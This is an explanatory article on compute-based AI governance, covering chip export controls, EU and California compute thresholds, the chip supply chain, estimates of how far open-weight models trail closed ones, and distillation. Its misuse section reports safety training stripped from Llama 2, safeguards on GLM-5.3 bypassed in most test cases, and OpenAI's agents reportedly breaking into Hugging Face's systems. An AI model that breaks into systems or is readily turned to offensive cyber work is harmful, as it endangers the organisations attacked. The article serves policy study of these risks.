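# Whether cheap AI hardware and open models undermine compute-based governance

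## What compute-based governance is and what it depends on

Compute-based governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power it needs. "Compute" means both the computing power used to build or run an AI model and the chips that supply it. A government might ban the sale of certain chips to a certain country, require developers to report any model built with more than a set amount of computation, or require data centres to verify their customers' identities. The approach relies on chips being harder to copy than programs or data sets, which spread at almost no cost. The chips behind the most capable models are expensive, and very few firms know how to make them.

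Critics doubt that this control will last. A model that was expensive to build may be cheap to run, some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and each generation of hardware does more computation for the same price. If capable models come to run on ordinary machines around the world, including in countries with no large data centres, then authority over large data centres may give much less control over AI than it seems to, though how much less depends on the basis of that authority.

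### Training, inference and why chips became a lever

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what output follows from a given input. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished weights, for instance to answer a question or write code. Developers measure the amount of computation used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

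Training a leading AI model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the field's standard statement of the case for compute governance, puts a leading training run at tens of thousands of chips and a single running copy of a large model at "perhaps only a few dozen chips". All the running copies together still use more chips than training does because so many people use them; Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference, or running models, made up 90% of its workload. Control over chips therefore constrains anyone who wants to train a leading model or serve millions of users far more than anyone who wants to run one copy.

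Compute, data and algorithms are the technical inputs to a model, and skilled people have to combine them. Compute gets special attention because adding more of it has so reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls roughly as a power of the compute spent on it, so that each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same proportion as the last one did. These laws are less reliable for predicting any particular skill, which can appear suddenly. Developers responded by using more compute, and the amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so companies made up the difference by buying more chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by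 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, chips and computing time take 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that have a known breakdown. The ability to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, had come to depend largely on access to chips.

### What makes compute governable

An input can be important to AI development and still be hard to govern. Talent is one example, because regulators have no good way to measure it. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which had a stake in such rules. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors called suspicion about that stake healthy.

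Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. Amazon announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model that analysts now use as a unit of AI computing capacity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers needed would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. It would be hard to hide that load from a power company. The paper concedes, however, that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, that an owner could put one underground, and that finding the building does not tell an inspector which models run inside it.

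Compute is excludable mainly because whoever holds a chip decides who can use it, and can disconnect it from the network. While one user's job occupies the chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. By contrast, deleting a published algorithm doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The paper's comparison of inputs and outputs rates compute "high" on all four properties. It rates a finished model "low" for detectability and "medium" for excludability. The excludability rating is presumably "medium" because a company can keep the weights on its own servers unless it chooses to release them or someone steals them.

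Compute is quantifiable, so a regulator who knows how many chips a company has can work out, within limits, what it is able to train. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second in the usual number format, and a real training run gets perhaps 30% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 94 million chip-hours, or a little over six months on all 20,000 of Amazon's chips. At the cloud price the paper used, \$5.60 per chip-hour, the run would cost around \$520 million. (The paper's own figure is "no less than \$100 million", which is what the same inputs give for a run the size of GPT-4's.)

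In 2020, the Taiwanese firm TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips at the most advanced sizes then in production, and Samsung held the rest.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge many of the objections to their own proposal. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and some narrow models are highly capable despite using little of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Denying chips to a country gives its companies a reason to smuggle them, rent them or build their own supply chain. Monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data, and central authority over such a valuable resource invites abuse by officials and lobbying by incumbents. The more ambitious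 tools, such as chips that a regulator could switch off remotely, were unproven when they wrote.

The main proposed safeguard was to confine controls to industrial-scale computing. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to them could leave almost everyone unaffected. It would exclude laptops, phones and gaming cards by design.

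### Who controls each step of the supply chain

Policymakers look for chokepoints, steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling them affects everyone downstream, and the AI chip supply chain has several. The Dutch company ASML, at the top of the chain, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without it, but much less efficiently.

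The next bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, a fast and costly kind that AI chips need. It comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. TSMC fabricates the processor and packages it with the memory. Nearly all the world's AI chips pass through TSMC, whichever company sells them. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

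Chip design is only somewhat more open. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for around half of those chips and over 66% of their computing capacity. Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres, followed by Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google's position is strengthening fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of its processors in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000, equivalent to two million H100s.

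Huawei is the exception to most of this. US controls cut it off from TSMC, and it now gets its Ascend chips through a separate Chinese manufacturing chain. Ascend chips were about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Control is weakest at the server stage, which comes after the chip. Nvidia sells complete eight-chip systems, but many other manufacturers also assemble servers, and buyers can move and resell the finished machines. Control is tighter at the cloud stage, where companies rent out computing by the hour. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated that market when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Geography reinforces their position, as Epoch AI estimates that 72% of all the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10% ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves under a fifth for all other countries combined.

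The chip supply chain favours the United States and a few allies, which have authority over almost every chokepoint in it. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory matter as much as controls on finished chips because they limit how fast anyone can build a rival supply chain.

### The instruments in use

Sastry and colleagues describe three broad uses of compute in governance: seeing who is building what, shifting resources between projects, and enforcing rules. Governments have tried a little of each. The United States and Britain, for example, give academics access to public AI computing. Only some of these measures have legal force.

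Export controls are the bluntest of them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. The rules score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 scores a little under 16,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The United States imposed further restrictions on AI chips in November 2026, according to Sandler, Travis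 & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

Training compute thresholds attach duties to a model once its training passes a certain number of operations, wherever the chips came from. The European Union has two. Above 10²³ operations, a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose, and its provider must provide basic documentation. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 such models. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk and requires safety assessments, under the European Commission's *Article 51*. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies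 AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They may contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual abilities pose no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. On that date, it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

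The 10²⁵ threshold is becoming outdated as more models pass it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) counted three or four models above it. Bertuzzi (April 2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, expected tens of models to pass it within months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so.

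California set its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers above the threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Starting by January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic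 risk" in future and may call for another law.

Checks on cloud customers are the least developed of the instruments. President Biden's October 2023 executive order would have made US cloud firms identify foreign customers who rented enough computing for a very large training run, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The export rules still contain a narrower version, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security requires Chinese buyers of the chips it now reviews case by case to have compliance procedures that include screening their own customers.

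Renting is the larger gap. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that US law restricts selling a chip to a Chinese company but does not clearly cover the same company renting the chip over the internet from a data centre abroad. However, Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* refers to official guidance under which some remote uses could already require a licence. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government explicit authority over remote access. It passed the House of Representatives on 12 January 2026, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July.

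### What the controls are for

Whether the spread of cheap hardware and open models undermines compute governance depends on what the governance is for. The same instruments are meant to serve at least three aims, and people who disagree about compute governance often have different aims in mind.

One aim is to keep a rival behind, which is the main logic of the US controls on China. This aim concerns the gap between the rival and the leader. If the cost of a given capability falls tenfold, the rival can afford what was out of reach last year, but the leader, with more chips, can use the same saving to go further. Sastry and colleagues drew this distinction between relative and absolute capability. They argued that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from a small number of developers whom governments can still regulate through their chips. On this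 view, the controls can succeed even if everyone has cheap models. The gap closes only if the follower can obtain the leader's work without matching its spending, or if extra compute stops improving models much. Chips also keep some value to the leader after a model has spread, since a rival with few chips can run only a limited number of copies.

Another aim is to keep a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a new pathogen, away from everyone who might misuse it. A model with that capability is just as dangerous when someone else has a better one. If costs keep falling, controlling frontier models can delay wide access to the capability, and the policy's value depends on how well governments use that time to stockpile vaccines, repair vulnerable software and screen orders for DNA. A single leak or publication can end the delay early. The most important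 measure for this aim is therefore the capability lag, the time between a closed frontier model reaching a given level of ability and an open or cheaper model matching it.

The third is to keep the option of halting development. Some people want governments to be able to stop the training of more powerful models, in one country or by international agreement, if the next generation looks too dangerous. Every training run large enough to advance the frontier would have to stay visible and stoppable, though models already in circulation would not need to be recalled. This is hard to achieve, because one hidden project could break the agreement. The tools for it barely exist. Sastry and colleagues sketched chips that would start a large job only after several parties had cryptographically signed the request, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons, but they called the idea speculative.

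### Three ways in which diffusion could weaken control

The simplest way compute-based governance could weaken is for the same result to require less compute. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, and better chips make each operation cheaper. According to Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia flagships, the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Part of that gain came from using shorter numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which can't be shortened much further. These trends create two problems for a legal compute threshold. Rising budgets push more models over it every year, and the models just under it become more capable.

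An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer performs the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations once, and everyone else can use the result without training a model themselves. The instruments above apply mainly to those who buy many chips or train large models, and a person who downloads a model needs to do neither. Modifying the model is also cheap. Sastry and colleagues cited researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight chatbot, with one graphics processor and $200. Building on this, they argued that regulators could never reliably find every running copy of a model and so had to act before or during training. That argument holds only where some authority can reach the developer before the weights are public.

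Hardware can also become more dispersed. The argument that compute is detectable assumes tens of thousands of chips in one place, but capable chips are also found in phones, laptops and gaming machines. Data-centre chips also stay in use for years. The median leading chip is used to train frontier models for 3.9 years after its release and remains widely used after that, often for less demanding work. Training itself might become dispersed if developers learn to split one run across many smaller sites. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered training across large numbers of linked gaming cards infeasible, though they saw nothing that ruled it out in principle and doubted that the loss of efficiency would deter a determined group. Dispersal does the most harm when combined with the other two changes. A few dozen chips in an ordinary building cannot train a frontier model from scratch, but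 they may be enough to adapt a published one.

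## Open-weight models, from the data centre to a single graphics card

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI had released the full version of o1, a similar model, the month before but kept its weights private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its model from December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took less than a sixth of the operations used to train GPT-4.

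Most of the leading open-weight models since then have also come from Chinese companies that US export controls leave short of chips. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek followed with V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai, another Beijing company, with GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out.

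Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, and Moonshot called it the first open model in the three-trillion class (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less.

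Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but the model page for *GLM-5.3* lists a licence specific to that model.

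### How far open models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day between 1 January and 28 May, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright.

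Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, shows how much the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. That put it above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). Under the strict rule, K2.6 had caught up only with GPT-5, but under the looser rule it could also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro. The gap averaged 8 points across the whole period, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models have not been catching up on this index.

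The lag looks somewhat longer for cyber skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cyber version of the same index in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3, the top open model, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The institute also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many sequential steps.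 There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it failed to keep track of a long plan.

CAISI found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The closest American match was GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science,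 abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than twelve times as high.

Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. It fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and measured the lag between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a ranking by users' votes. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model in the data from the South Korean firm LG, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science in July 2025, seven months after o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI's list of its findings on open models, which runs to late October 2026, has no later estimate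 for consumer cards.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Open models on one consumer card against the closed frontier | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models against the closed frontier, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against US models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
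| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in cyber | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated gap between V4 Pro and American models depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with models about eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. On a well-known public coding benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. A few months later, GLM-5.2 also did much worse on the private test, scoring 42% compared with 75% on the public one.

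Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, and questions from a public test can end up in the training data. Developers of closed models face the same temptation, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse relative to closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Epoch AI therefore thinks its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. Its index also leaves out closed models that companies have built but not released.

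K3's reception followed the same course. Moonshot launched it 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, so its headline benchmarks, taken at face value, implied that the gap had nearly closed. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argued that the benchmarks overstated K3's progress. A week after the launch, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program runs, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

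Estimates of the gap also depend on when they are made. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading lab jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and narrow the gap until the next jump. An estimate made just after a jump will therefore be longer than one made just before. This limits AISI's estimate of four to seven months, which came from testing whether open models matched the closed models of late 2025 and February 2026. AISI warned that the result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

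In August, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, about four months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's longer figure need not contradict theirs, because two models can share an ability but differ considerably in how reliably they use it.

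A government trying to keep a rival behind should give more weight to the private tests, because it cares about the rival's real ability across many fields. A defender preparing for misuse is safer planning around the shortest credible lag in the dangerous field, which is about four months in cyber.

### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how AI capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. Under the *access effect*, more actors can afford to reach a given level of capability. Under the *performance effect*, every actor, including the largest spenders, gets a better model for the same money. Large spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and may keep their lead while older capabilities spread to others.

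Suppose that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, so performance per dollar doubles every 2.2 years. The first figure is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Together, these gains would multiply efficiency per dollar by about 4.1 each year, or by 69 over three years.

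A capability that costs \$100 million to train today would then cost about \$1.4 million in three years, which many small companies and some universities could afford. A developer that still spends \$100 million would get 69 times as much *effective compute* as it does today, measured by how much compute the same result would have needed with today's chips and algorithms. It would therefore also have 69 times as much as the newcomer. Under the scaling laws, a 69-fold increase cuts a model's error a little less than two tenfold increases would. That improvement may be decisive for research at the edge of a field, but it adds almost nothing on a task that the cheaper model already does reliably.

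Other estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and put the yearly gain at 16 to 60 times. He counted improvements made after the main training run, which Ho and colleagues mostly did not. The same \$100 million example then comes out very differently:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
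|---|---|---|
| 3 times | \$24 million | \$1.4 million |
| 16 times | \$4.6 million | \$9,500 |
| 60 times | \$1.2 million | \$180 |

One year at the fastest rate achieves as much as three years at the slowest. The \$180 figure is not believable as a forecast, because it extends a rate measured over about two years for another three and assumes that the gains never run out. Scher was also measuring *catch-up*, the falling cost of reaching a level that somebody has already reached. A follower can study the leader's published methods and train on the leader's outputs, but the leader has nobody to copy. It would therefore be wrong to apply the factor of 60 to the performance effect and conclude that a fixed budget will buy about 555,000 times more effective compute at the frontier. If the high estimates are right about catch-up, the access effect is much stronger than the performance effect,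 and the leader's advantage is less secure than Pilz, Heim and Brown's model suggests.

The measured lags allow a rough check on this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If budgets stay fixed and efficiency grows 4.1 times a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 20 months to reach the leader's present level. If both also keep raising their training compute fourfold a year, the historical pace, this falls to about 11 months. The actual lag is four to eight months. Chinese developers may put a larger share of their compute into training their best models, which would explain some of the difference. Imitation, which general efficiency gains do not capture, probably explains the rest.

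### The hardware an open model needs

Publishing the weights takes the access effect much further than cheaper training does, because the model becomes free to obtain. Running the best open models still takes a great deal of hardware.

Memory is the main obstacle, because a graphics card works quickly only on weights that fit in its own memory. Developers usually shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes it slightly less accurate. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 44 cards. Moonshot's published files total 1.56 terabytes and would need 49 cards (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The cards would cost over \$100,000 at 2025 prices, not including the machines to hold them and the fast connections between them. CAISI ran even the smaller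 GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips.

Many large open models use only some of their parameters for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion at a time. This saves computation and electricity but does little to reduce the memory needed, because different words use different parts of the model and all the parts have to be available.

A model with 32 billion parameters fits on one graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI estimates that the weights, at roughly 4 bits each, take about 17 gigabytes, the working memory for a text of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes another 7, and supporting software takes about 2. The total is 26 or 27 gigabytes. Epoch AI puts the ceiling for such a card at around 40 billion parameters, up from about 27 billion for the previous generation, which had 24 gigabytes.

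That calculation assumes fairly short answers. Models that reason at length often write 20,000 tokens, which increases the working memory to about 16 gigabytes. The same 32-billion-parameter model would then need 35 gigabytes in total and would no longer fit on the card without further compression. Owners can move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, but this makes answers much slower. A single card therefore limits both the size of the model and the length of its reasoning, and much of the recent progress has come from longer reasoning.

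Most people who use K3 or GLM-5.3 will rent it from a company that has the chips. Renting is cheap. AISI calculated that, at list prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about \$85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Control over data-centre chips therefore still extends to most use of the largest open models, through the companies that host them. This control is weaker than it is over a closed model, because any host in any country can offer the same weights and a customer refused by one host can go to another. It does not extend to models run on privately owned cards, because they have no host.

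### Distillation, longer inference and compute thresholds

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used it in January 2025 to make small versions of R1. For one of them, it took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained it further on R1's written reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's version scores 62% on the graduate-level science test, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own chat version. A later distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61%, about twice GPT-4's score in June 2023.

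Here the teacher's owner did the distilling, but a developer can also distil a rival's closed model by sending it large numbers of questions and training on the answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported a suggestion by the security firm Graphistry that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on the hardest cyber tasks. That would make sense if distillation transfers skills less well when the teacher rarely shows them.

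Distillation is a problem for training compute thresholds because the student model inherits abilities from the teacher's training. A threshold that counts only the operations the student's developer performed leaves out that training, which may have taken many times more operations. The teacher's developer does meet the threshold, but its duties, such as safety assessments, do not pass to a developer who trains a student on the teacher's answers.

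Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability, whatever the cause. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of GPT-4's total, yet it scores 22 points higher on the Capabilities Index. It comes within two points of GPT-5, which appeared six months earlier and took about eleven times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both above the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while K2.5 is below it, as are the leading open models of 2025 for which Epoch AI has estimates, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities equivalent, but this is only a partial remedy because it would have to examine models one by one, which the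 threshold is meant to avoid.

Much recent improvement has come from *post-training*, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Even when a compute threshold counts post-training, as California's does, two models with the same base and perhaps similar total compute can differ sharply in one dangerous skill, as these two did in cyber.

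A user can also raise a model's performance after training by letting it think for longer or make more attempts. Lyptus Research measured this effect on cyber tasks, using the time a person would need to do the longest tasks a model can complete. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when its limit was raised from two million tokens to ten million. Both runs used the same weights, so a count of training operations could not have distinguished them. A regulator who tested the model only at the lower limit would have underrated it.

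Longer inference, by contrast, makes controls over chips more effective. A user who generates five times as many tokens needs five times as much computing power, or five times as long. If the strongest results come from running many copies of a model for a long time, a leader's larger stock of chips matters more, even after the model has spread. As inference grows longer, thresholds on training compute become less effective, while control over large amounts of inference hardware becomes somewhat more effective. Such control is most useful for keeping a rival behind. It helps much less against a small group that needs only one successful attack and can wait for it.

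### Misuse of open models

When a company runs a closed model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a company permanently gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often remove.

The leading open models refuse harmful requests inconsistently, even before anyone removes their safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to develop working attacks when this was set as an autonomous task without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.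 Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated cases. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own protected models.

K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small, weakly defended and unmonitored, and K3 started with access to it, so the result is weak evidence of what the model could do against a well-run company. In an Epoch AI test on real software, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about \$1,000 each, according to a summary by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Software makers have long relied on attackers needing time and skill to do this,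 and they may now have to deliver fixes much faster.

All of this evidence comes from controlled tests with skilled evaluators. It shows that people can use the capability without any developer's supervision, but not how often criminals do so or how much it adds to what they could already do. It also concerns the largest open models, which need server hardware. The lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one card is based on exam-style tests and users' votes, neither of which measures the ability to carry out a long autonomous attack. The trend in general ability suggests that a home computer could match GLM-5.3's cyber skills within a year, but that is not enough evidence to assume it will.

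Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts most of these weights, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The Next Web also writes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release reportedly covers certain closed models but not open ones.

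## United States controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

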